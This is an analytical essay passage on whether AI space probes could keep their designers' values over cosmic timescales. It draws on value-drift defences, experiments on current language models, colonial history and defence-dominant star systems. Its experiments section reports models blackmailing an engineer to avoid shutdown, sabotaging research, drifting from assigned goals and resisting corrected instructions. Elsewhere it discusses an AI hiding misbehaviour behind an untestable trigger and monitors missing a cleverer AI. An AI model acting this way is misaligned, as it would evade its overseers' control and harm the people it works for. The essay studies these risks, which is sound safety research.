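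Designers can avoid much of this by not asking for proofs. If they trusted the original, they can trust an exact copy, and the probe can check that a copy is exact by comparing the two files bit by bit. The problem returns when the successor differs from its parent. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on tiling, suggests assuming that the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI it trains becomes very capable. On a probe, this would mean allowing new knowledge but no new ways of learning.

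Stuart Armstrong, co-author of *Eternity in six hours*, pointed out that Löb's theorem also does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. In the paper, one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before they knew their situation.

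The simplest theorem by Demski and colleagues covers an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a real agent has to do new thinking as it acts. They prove a similar theorem for an agent that decides one case at a time, but only by assuming that its separate decisions already fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They say such theorems are a long way from yielding practical advice.

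The condition that rewards depend only on behaviour may also fail for space probes, because a rival could inspect a probe's code and make deals only with certain kinds of mind. An agent with no preference for changing itself may also have no preference against it, so its indifference would give little protection against change over a million decisions.

### Six defences on a lone probe

A group of minds might keep its goals even if no one can guarantee that a single mind would. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution run by AIs could stay faithful to its purpose when some of the AIs drifted from it. A probe could carry the whole institution, since one computer can run many copies of an AI.

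The simplest defence against changes in an AI's goals is to reset it to an earlier, well-tested state. This suits jobs that need little memory. A mining robot, for example, could start every morning with the mind it had at launch. But an AI that has studied an ocean for a century needs its notes, so it cannot be reset daily.

For hard decisions, the institution can run an unchanged copy of an AI as a judge. This AI might have spent years before launch discussing difficult cases with the designers. The probe stores the copy, starts it when the question about the ocean comes up, tells it only what it needs to know and asks for a verdict. Because the copy hasn't run since it was stored, its goals have had no chance to drift beforehand. It needs no contact with Earth, so it works equally well 1,000 light-years away.

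The archived judge also keeps drift from accumulating. Suppose each generation of learning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently altering a probe's values. If probes pass on their altered values, almost none at the end of a 10,000-hop wave will have the original ones. If each probe instead refers its important decisions to the archived judge, its risk stays at about one in a thousand, however many generations came before it. But offspring also need their parent's knowledge, and a parent that has drifted may give them a slanted account of it.

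The judge's briefing can also be slanted, because someone has to choose what goes into it. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore wake many copies and give them the evidence in different orders and with different summaries. If the verdict changes with whether a copy first heard that the structures divide or that they have no genes, it depends on something other than the facts. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies, and then debate the result. A probe can do all this alone. It will have little computing power when the question about the ocean comes up, because it won't have mined any metal yet, but it could run the copies one after another if it has enough time.

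A majority vote then removes disagreement due to chance. If each of eleven copies goes wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about six times in a million. But if 1 per cent of cases involve an argument that misleads all the copies, the majority is wrong at least 1 per cent of the time, no matter how many copies vote. Giving the copies different backgrounds, as Finnveden and colleagues recommend, helps only when a copy's background affects whether the argument misleads it.

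AI supervisors that have changed less can catch some of this shared drift. A researcher AI might think about the ocean for decades while a copy that has spent only a few days on the subject approves or rejects each of the researcher's conclusions. If the fresh copy hears an accurate summary and is sure that the researcher has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution treats this as a sign of drift. Supervisors with tools for reading an AI's internal workings might notice that its goals had changed without hearing the argument that changed them.

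Supervisors can miss things if the AI they watch is cleverer than they are, so the safest probe would never improve its AI. Some situations are also impossible to rehearse. An AI might plan to misbehave only when it sees a signal that its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever an input is clearly unlike anything in the tests, which could be most of the time at a new star.

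As a last resort, the institution can refuse to consider certain questions. If a problem repeatedly divides the judges or seems to corrupt them, the institution chooses a safe but imperfect option and trains simple AIs to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the others. The probe would leave the ocean alone and look for metal elsewhere. This needs no help from home, but it takes time that a probe in a race might not have.

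All six defences therefore work without contact, though with some drawbacks. Contact is necessary, however, for the arrangement that Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour for complex goals, in which everyone else follows the rulings of a central interpreter. The interpreter could use enormous resources to get each ruling right. Supervisors would only have to check that an AI could predict the rulings and meant to obey them, which is easier than checking its grasp of a complicated set of values. An AI in doubt would ask the interpreter, and a single ruling would keep all parts of the institution from diverging.

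The case for a shared interpreter holds only as far as communication allows. The probe at the icy moon would wait 2,000 years for a ruling, so it and every other distant probe must carry their own interpreters. These start out identical but hear different cases, and each ruling may influence the next, so they may come to disagree about whether growth and division are enough for life. If colonization spreads in slow waves, neighbours 10 light-years apart could partly avoid this problem by sharing an interpreter and waiting 20 years for an answer, but probes that fly straight to other galaxies could not.

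Finnveden and colleagues warn that constant resetting and testing would be seriously wrong if done to humans, and might be wrong if done to AIs that can suffer. They include these methods partly because unscrupulous people might use them anyway.

### How confident are they?

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid. They are less certain that AIs can be given the intended values and made to keep them. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

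They are most confident of stability for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology and so avoid most reasons to change. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they still think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and they say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

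The 20 per cent refers to what is feasible for an institution that faces no serious rival and invests heavily in stability, so it is not a forecast that any probe will keep its goals. The most confident estimate also depends on being able to stop learning almost entirely. A civilisation on Earth can do this, but an expanding fleet has to keep learning until it has settled its last star.

### If reflection leads everyone to the same place

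A change of values, which all these defences treat as a fault, might instead be a discovery. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to find, probes that started with very different goals could come to agree after enough reflection. Finnveden and colleagues mention another way their behaviour could converge, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a big enough universe, many distant agents reason in similar ways, so an agent that decides to compromise has evidence that others are doing the same. Each might then promote a mixture of everyone's values because this serves its own values best, and they would act alike without agreeing about what is good in itself.

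Finnveden and colleagues' central claim is that people could stabilise many different value systems. They accept that if either route works, this claim would be false for institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously.

Bostrom argues that intelligence alone might not bring this about. Even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an AI could be excellent at prediction and planning and still lack the ability to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning his life so that all his suffering happened on Tuesdays.

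An institution can also avoid convergence on purpose by refusing to let anyone examine its values. Finnveden and colleagues note that even an incoherent set of values could last this way. Voting would not reveal what had been lost. If an argument persuades every copy, in whatever order they hear the evidence, the vote is unanimous whether they were persuaded because they share a flaw or because the argument is true. A cautious institution would reset the copies in either case.

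Designers would find it hard to ban philosophy completely, because a probe at the ocean would face the question of what life is anyway. The AI could still take the safe option and think no further. If some designers launched probes that reflect and others launched ones that refuse to, the reflective probes might gradually come to agree with each other, while the rest kept the goals they were launched with.

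## Experiments on current AI systems: do trained goals hold?

Preserving the first probe's goals helps its designers only if those are the goals they meant to give it. Experiments on the language models of 2025 and 2026 can test how well training gives a model the values its developers intend, whether the model keeps to a goal through a long task, and whether it passes unintended traits to another model that learns from it. But the longest runs last days, and none involves a machine that builds its own hardware.

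### Teaching reasons or teaching answers

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic found that models from several developers, including its own Claude, sometimes took drastic steps in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude's failures largely to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own, using tools such as e-mail. In this unfamiliar setting it seems to have drawn on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

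The obvious remedy was to train the model on cases like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They selected about 10,000 responses in which it declined to do so and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of text are in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word.

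| Extra training material | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% or less |

In the advice set, a user, not the AI, could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The AI helps the user think it through in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Much of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues left that step out, the rate was 19 per cent.

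The two approaches differed more on tests that resembled neither one's training data. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had also used test-like cases to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly released model. It almost never resorted to blackmail, and its blackmail rate was close to that of the later Claude Opus 4.5, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

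Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a similar experiment, the improvement from constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Even Claude Opus 4.5, however, still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, because it had learned what Claude's values were supposed to be without fully adopting them.

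This is mildly encouraging for the AI at the icy moon. Designers can't list every kind of ocean in advance, so they need training that carries over to cases they never thought of, and teaching reasons seems to work better for this than teaching answers. But advising a user is much more similar to refusing to blackmail an engineer than either is to judging alien chemistry.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the more direct kind of training generalized poorly. Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing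 it down, which makes it harder to check what values they have.

Other groups have had mixed results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, let AI agents design training against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, each fault already had a public test that showed when a remedy was working. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour broadly. They succeeded with one open model but got much weaker results with others, perhaps because their training data was not good enough or because the newer models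 had less room to improve.

### Keeping to a goal during long tasks

Even if training gives an AI the intended goals, it has to keep acting on them for a long time. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt (a model's standing instructions) gave each a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. News items and e-mails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit. A drift score of 0 meant that the model favoured stocks that suited its assigned goal at least as much as it did without the pressure, and 1 was the maximum. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Adding two sentences that told the model to pursue only that goal removed nearly all of the drift.

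A harder version of the test resembles the plan of expanding first and building later. The models had to pursue profit for a while, purely as a means, and then return to cutting emissions. They drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 rounds. All four models were worse at selling their old holdings than at buying the right new ones. A probe with the same weakness might start building its civilisation without shutting down its launchers.

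Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the profit phase with equally long filler text, most of the drift scores fell, so distance from the instructions could not be the main cause of drift. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, a probe's AI would have a very long record of its own behaviour to imitate after a million years of expansion.

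Newer models keep to their goals much better, but many struggle when they take over from a model that has already drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, all the newer models kept to their goal for 30 rounds, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had them take over from the older GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, but only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test that included a change of goals.

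Under the proposal to reset a probe's AI to an archived state, its predecessor's notes could influence the restored copy, as GPT-4o mini's record influenced the newer models. Giving the copy a short factual briefing might therefore be safer than giving it a full log.

A perfect score on such tests is weak evidence about long periods. If each round carried an independent 1 per cent chance of lasting drift, a model would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing ten runs of 30 rounds without drifting. A probe that made one such decision a month at the same risk would have about a 95 per cent chance of drifting within 25 years.

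*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes a much longer test called Vending-Bench, in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's working memory was. The survey also describes how agents can lose track of their goals when software compresses their records to save space. At 50 tokens a second, 20 million tokens take less than five days. A century of study at the icy moon would last about 8,000 times as long and involve far more compression.

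In all these experiments the goals came from written instructions, and Arike and colleagues point out that goals from training may behave differently. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested written instructions against trained goals. They gave coding agents twelve tasks and one rule, while comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. In one test the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks. GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth task was breaking it in all ten runs. When the rule demanded security and the comments argued for speed, the model hardly drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to the speed rule but gave way when the comments appealed to privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite, abandoning a privacy rule to preserve useful data.

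Developers commonly try to instil security and privacy as values, so in two of the three models, training seems to have overridden instructions. If a probe's AI were similar, its designers could not rely on a written rule to override its trained values. Rivals could also appeal to those values to persuade the probe to disobey its orders.

The developers of these models did not build them to stay the same for ever. The experiments barely test the defences that Finnveden and colleagues recommend, such as majority votes among many copies, and a purpose-built system could keep its goals far more reliably. The drift results are therefore better evidence of what happens by default than of what determined designers could achieve.

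### Traits that pass through training data

A probe can copy its AI exactly without training anything. But if it builds a better AI for the next probes, it may use the old AI to train the new one, as developers already do. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write their advice set. They chose it over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

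Choosing a good "teacher" model and inspecting what it writes may not be enough to control what a "student" model learns from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell the teacher, for example, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter out everything except the numbers, then train the student on them. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before.

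The effect is strongest when teacher and student start out as the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the two had in common, using the small open models Pythia and OLMo. For each pairing, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The last column gives those students' typical rise in the probability of naming the animal.

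| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A typical student with a different origin therefore picked up very little, but some picked up more, and the largest rise among students with different starting weights and data order was 61 points.

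Filtering is difficult because the numbers need not contain any message to affect the students. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred with the same frequencies. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, and OLMo students 5 to 36 per cent. Inspecting the teacher also has limits. In another experiment, the students wrote their own text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each next word. Teachers that learned their preference from first-person documents held it more strongly than teachers trained on third-person documents, but passed on less of it.

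Nief and colleagues regard the effect as fragile. In Qwen2.5-7B, it disappeared when they retrained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find it after full retraining, but in a model about 40 times smaller, so it is unclear whether the effect survives full retraining in large models. The effect also depends on the system prompt. In one case, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. This makes the effect a poor way to transmit values on purpose. Inspectors could also miss most of an unwanted trait in a probe's successor if they tested it under a different system prompt from the one used in training.

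These experiments each involve one teacher, one student and a harmless preference, so they don't show whether a trait would fade or grow over thousands of rounds of retraining. Exact copying avoids the problem, which gives designers who want stability another reason to forbid their probes from improving their own AI.

### What a faithful fleet would preserve

The defences against drift would preserve whatever values training had actually produced. Suppose the designers want the AI to spare anything that might be alive, but training has given it the slightly different rule of sparing anything a human tester would recognise as alive. The two rules might give the same result in every test on Earth but could give different results at the icy moon.

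Every copy would share this mistake, so neither error correction nor a vote among archived judges would catch it. A random fault in one probe might lead to the loss of one ocean, but this mistake would recur wherever the same question arose, locking in values that nobody had chosen. If one star in a thousand had such a moon, a fleet that settled 100 billion stars would make the wrong decision 100 million times.

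More testing before launch would help, though Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't cover. Designers could also correct the AI after launch, provided it accepts the correction. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions. GPT-5.1 switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually did switch, so the problem may disappear as models improve.

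But Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. A probe that treats every new instruction as pressure to abandon its goals would be very stable but impossible to repair. If designers learn how to make an AI's values permanent before they can check what those values are, they would do better to leave the probe open to correction, even if its values then drift somewhat.

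## The historical record: distant colonies and the rule of founders

Designers who keep a probe open to correction must govern it through slow messages, as empires governed their colonies for centuries. If contact fails, the colony has only the values its founders brought. History offers some evidence on both situations, but all of it is about people, who die and leave their work to others.

### Three months by sea

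Forethought's article on nightwatchmen cites the researcher Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. The article adds that it is unclear how quickly control weakens as the delay grows.

Britain kept its colonies in New South Wales when the voyage there averaged about four months, around 1840, according to Hatton (2025) in *Migration to Australia, the Transition from Sail to Steam*. So even the Australian example does not make three months an upper limit. A fast clipper with good winds needed little more than two months, according to Museums Victoria's *Journeys to Australia*. By 1879 letters to Melbourne took six weeks, according to a question to the Postmaster General in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Spain governed the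 Philippines over a much longer delay.

| Route | Period | One-way time |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to New South Wales, emigrant ships | 1837–41 | 124 days |
| Britain to New South Wales, emigrant ships | 1879–83 | 86 days |
| Britain to Melbourne, letters | 1879 | 41 to 42 days |
| Madrid to Manila, letters | 16th and 17th centuries | 1.5 to 2.5 years (half the round trip) |

People could travel even more slowly than letters. Levesque's *The History of Micronesia* prints a letter in which an archbishop of Manila tells Philip II that he arrived three years after leaving Madrid. Spain still held Manila from 1571 to 1898, with one short interruption, despite an early delay six to ten times as long as Kohler's figure.

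A short delay did not guarantee obedience either. Britain's American colonies were only about six to eight weeks away by sail when they rebelled in 1775. Spain lost the Philippines to the American navy when Manila already had a telegraph cable, which counts against the claim in The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* that "Distance, not ideology, ends empires". Kohler's three months is therefore more a description of one well-known empire in the middle of its history than a limit.

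### Who decided on the spot

Slow messages limited what the centre could decide. The philosopher John Stuart Mill worked for 35 years in the London office that drafted the East India Company's despatches, and in 1852 he described the system to a parliamentary committee. In an emergency such as a war, he said, everything depended on the governor-general in India, and London could only comment afterwards, which might influence the next case (Mill 1990, *Writings on India*). By then a letter took only about six weeks, but that was still too long for a crisis.

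On internal reforms, by contrast, Mill knew of no great measure that the government of India had adopted without long discussion with London. Officials in India could nearly always tell from earlier despatches whether their superiors would approve of a plan. Finnveden and colleagues want an AI to predict the rulings of a central interpreter in a similar way. In London, the Company's directors drafted each despatch, and a government board could alter it before it was sent. Mill thought two independent reviews much safer than one. Designers who send corrections to probes would have even more reason for such a check, because they might wait centuries to learn that an order was a mistake.

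Under Spanish rule, Manila could take some of its business to the viceroy in Mexico City, who was nearer than the king, and it sent representatives with power of attorney to plead its case in Madrid. Spanish law also let officials overseas suspend a royal order based on false information while they appealed to the king, under the formula "I obey but do not comply". *L'empire du soleil couchant* (2025), a study of communications between Spain and Manila, concludes that these never formed a system and that everyone had to keep adapting to the distance.

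Britain gave its settler colonies most of the power. In 1858 a speaker in the Commons said experience had taught Parliament that colonists governed themselves better than Britain could "at this distance" (Hansard). But he wanted India, which he called a conquest and not a colony, to remain under a government in England. How much power a central government delegated therefore depended on whom it trusted as well as on the communication delay.

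Designers would wait 8.5 years for a reply from a probe at the nearest star, only about two or three times as long as Manila waited for a reply from Madrid. Patient institutions might manage that. But Madrid and London could also replace a governor, send troops and reward officials who hoped to come home, and these powers gave them much of the control that letters could not. Designers would have none of these powers at the icy moon. Olson (2022) calculates that if an intergalactic civilisation expands faster than about 26 per cent of light speed, signals from most of its final volume can never reach home. Almost everything would then depend on the values the probes took with them.

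### First settlers

In 1973 the geographer Wilbur Zelinsky proposed a doctrine of "first effective settlement". It holds that the first group to build a lasting society in an empty territory, or in one whose inhabitants it has driven out, shapes the later culture far out of proportion to its size. A few hundred colonists can matter more than tens of thousands of immigrants who arrive generations later. The first AI to build industry at a star would be an extreme case of first effective settlement.

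The historian David Hackett Fischer gave the best-known account of such founder effects in *Albion's Seed* (1989). He traced four regional cultures of the United States to four migrations between 1629 and 1775. Puritans moved from eastern England to Massachusetts, and royalist gentry and their servants moved from southern England to Virginia. Quakers from the north Midlands settled the Delaware valley, and people from the borderlands of northern Britain and from Ireland settled the Appalachian backcountry. Fischer argued that each group kept its own ways of speaking, raising children and understanding liberty.

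Historians can choose examples that fit their argument, so statistical tests are useful. Jaworski and Kimbrough's *The Emergence of Regional Cultures in the United States* uses an algorithm to group counties by the first names in census records from 1850 to 1930. The groups matched known patterns of settlement and stayed stable throughout the period. The deepest division ran between North and South, with New England, the Mid-Atlantic, Appalachia and the Deep South as smaller regions. This supports Fischer's map more than his claims about beliefs, since a family can keep using a name after forgetting why its ancestors chose it.

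Haddad's *Settlers and Norms* (2022) tests Zelinsky's doctrine on something closer to values. It measures early settlers' culture by women's employment, suffrage and financial rights in the places the settlers came from. In counties with more settlers from places favourable to women, more women worked, both at the time and much later. A 2023 version focuses on the moment a county was formed. It also separates new counties from those carved out of settled regions, because the new ones are closer to the "empty" territory Zelinsky had in mind, which was in fact home to Native Americans.

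A frontier can also change the people who settle it. *Frontier Culture* (Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse, 2017) measured how long each American county spent on the frontier between 1790 and 1890. Frontier counties were more individualistic, and the difference outlasted the frontier. This was partly because individualists were more likely to move there, and partly because life on the frontier rewarded self-reliance. A fleet of probes would also spend its formative period on a frontier, and habits that helped it expand might persist after the expansion ended.

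Founders may also not share the values of those who hope to rule through them. *The Anglosphere in America* quotes Zelinsky's conclusion that the migrants to America were in no sense a representative sample of the population they left. A founder effect preserves the values of those who went, and the Puritans had left England partly because they disagreed with its rulers. An imperfectly trained probe would likewise be a founder whose values differed from those of its designers.

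### Islands out of contact

Polynesia is a better test of the effects of isolation than American counties, which shared a government, a language and a steady flow of migrants. Voyagers carried one ancestral culture to islands across the Pacific, and many of those islands later lost long-distance contact with each other. When James Cook reached New Zealand in 1769, Tupaia, a priest and navigator from the Society Islands, could talk with the Māori he met, although their ancestors had arrived about five centuries earlier.

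Politics diverged much further than language. In Hawaii, kings came to rule whole islands, while the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, lived in small groups without strong leaders. Jared Diamond argues in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that these differences came mostly from the islands' size, climate and resources. The Chathams were too cold for Polynesian crops, so the settlers went back to hunting and gathering. They also renounced war and kept to that rule for centuries. In 1835 about 900 Māori invaded. The Moriori met, decided to keep their law of peace, and offered to share the islands. The invaders killed more than 200 of them and enslaved the rest.

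The Moriori case shows that values can both diverge and persist. Within a few centuries, two branches of one people had reached opposite rules about violence, and the peaceful branch kept its rule until its relatives arrived with guns. Forethought's article on nightwatchmen assumes that star systems would drift from their parent civilisations in a similar way, so some would almost certainly go badly wrong. That inference is reasonable for human colonies but weaker for AIs that can consult an unchanged copy of their founder.

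### The American Constitution

MacAskill gives the American founders as an example of people whose values might last for an extremely long time. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form and gained power for more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence, and AI then enforces institutions built on the same ideals, the founders will have steered the distant future in a direction they would have preferred.

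MacAskill offers this as a possibility, but two facts weaken the case for it. The original US Constitution protected slavery, and later generations abolished it by amendment, so part of what lasted was a procedure for change. The Constitution's long survival is also exceptional. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted only about 19 years.

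MacAskill calls the mechanism that would turn long rule into permanent rule "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. It would pass a billion years after 27 stages. But if each stage carried a 5 per cent risk of failure, the chance of completing all 27 would be 25 per cent. With a 1 per cent risk, it would be 76 per cent. Each extension would have to be far more reliable than anything rulers have managed so far.

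### Why past instability may be a poor guide

No state has lasted even ten thousand years, which seems to be strong evidence against lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues reply that states fell from causes that AI could remove, and they discuss four without claiming that the list is complete. Their argument weakens the historical evidence against stability but is not evidence for stability.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious reason regimes fall. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also unsettle a state by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no foreigners, but a fleet of probes could easily create some. Rival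 launches, mutated probes and aliens would all count as foreigners, so AI-run probes would remove this threat only if a single group controlled every launch or each star could hold out against attack.

Probes would do much more to prevent change caused by ageing and succession. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558, and Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass within a year. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because so many lose power in other ways. An AI need not age, and it can survive accidents through its copies. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.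 Still, a probe faces the succession problem again every time it replaces its AI with a better one. Removing death would also hinder moral progress if that progress, like scientific progress in Max Planck's account, depends on new generations replacing old ones.

New technology has changed values as well as toppling governments. Farming drew people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect these disruptions to end at technological maturity, when people or AIs have invented everything important. They could end sooner if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could help a weaker rival overtake it. Whether probes avoid such disruptions depends on when they leave. A fleet launched before maturity could meet faster or better-armed probes built later, and its own AIs would keep inventing things at different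 stars.

The remaining cause is rebellion, either by soldiers or officials on whom a ruler depends, or by a population while the soldiers and officials stay loyal. Finnveden and colleagues argue that loyal AIs in every essential post would rule out the first kind, and that overwhelming force would rule out the second. An uncrewed probe carries no population or human garrison that could rebel, but its designers depend completely on its AI. If that AI were disloyal, it could rebel too far away for anyone to suppress it. A population might also appear later, if the probe founds a society. MacAskill notes that a regime able to design its citizens could make them endorse it, and would then hardly need to watch them.

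### Founders who never die

Every founder in these examples died, and none could leave an exact copy of themselves, though writing came closest. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the Bible still influence the world more than people who lived before writing, but nobody can ask them about a technology they never saw. Readers have to interpret the text, and they have disagreed about it for two thousand years. An archived AI could answer new questions itself. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

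No historical case shows whether such an agent would remain faithful, and even a very long trial would provide only weak evidence. If an agent had run for 5,000 years, about the length of recorded history, without its values changing, and the risk of change were constant, we could be 95 per cent confident only that changes happen less often than once in about 1,700 years. Showing with the same confidence that they happen less than once in a million years would take 3 million years of observation without a change. A thousand copies could provide that in 3,000 years, but only if they failed independently, and exact copies share the same flaws.

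## Strategic analysis: could the first claims to stars be held for ever?

A probe could keep its designers' values perfectly and still lose its star to somebody else's probe. MacAskill, in his 2025 essay for Forethought, argues that settling space might end conquest. If star systems are strongly defence-dominant, meaning that holding one requires far fewer resources than capturing it, whoever reaches a star first can keep it indefinitely. Owners might later sell stars or give them away, but the initial distribution would still influence who ends up with them.

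A hundred groups that each held a hundredth of the Galaxy's stars could be as secure as one group that held them all. The rule for first claims would therefore matter a great deal. If stars belong to whoever reaches them first, they go to whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, while an auction would favour whoever is richest.

Defenders have lost their advantage before. MacAskill gives the examples of castles and trenches, which new weapons eventually overcame. A defensive advantage could last for ever only if it still existed at technological maturity, when nobody can invent a better weapon.

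A new owner could reach lock-in escape velocity in the same way as MacAskill's world government, so it would not need permanent security on arrival. A 30-gram replicator that has just landed could lose to almost any rival. But if it survives long enough to build a factory, the factory can build defences, which protect it while it builds better ones. MacAskill adds that the point of no return may come well before anyone can hold power permanently, since a temporary lead may be enough to gain that ability.

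MacAskill's estimate that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century covers much more than space, including AI-run institutions, rulers who never age and people who fix their own beliefs. It is a personal judgement. Variance is measured in squared units, so losing a third of it narrows the typical spread by only about 18 per cent. The figure is also an average over the ways this century could go, so a one-in-three chance that events settle everything and a two-in-three chance that they settle nothing would give the same result.

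### Why a star might be easy to hold

Suppose the probe at the icy moon has surrounded its star with a swarm of solar collectors, and a rival 10 light-years away has an equal swarm and wants the system. The rival sends an invasion force at 80 per cent of light speed. Light from the launch reaches the defender two and a half years before the force does. The rival also had to choose the size of the force using observations that were already 10 years old, and the flight takes another 12.5 years. If the defender's industry doubles every year, it will be about six million times larger when the force arrives than it was in those observations.

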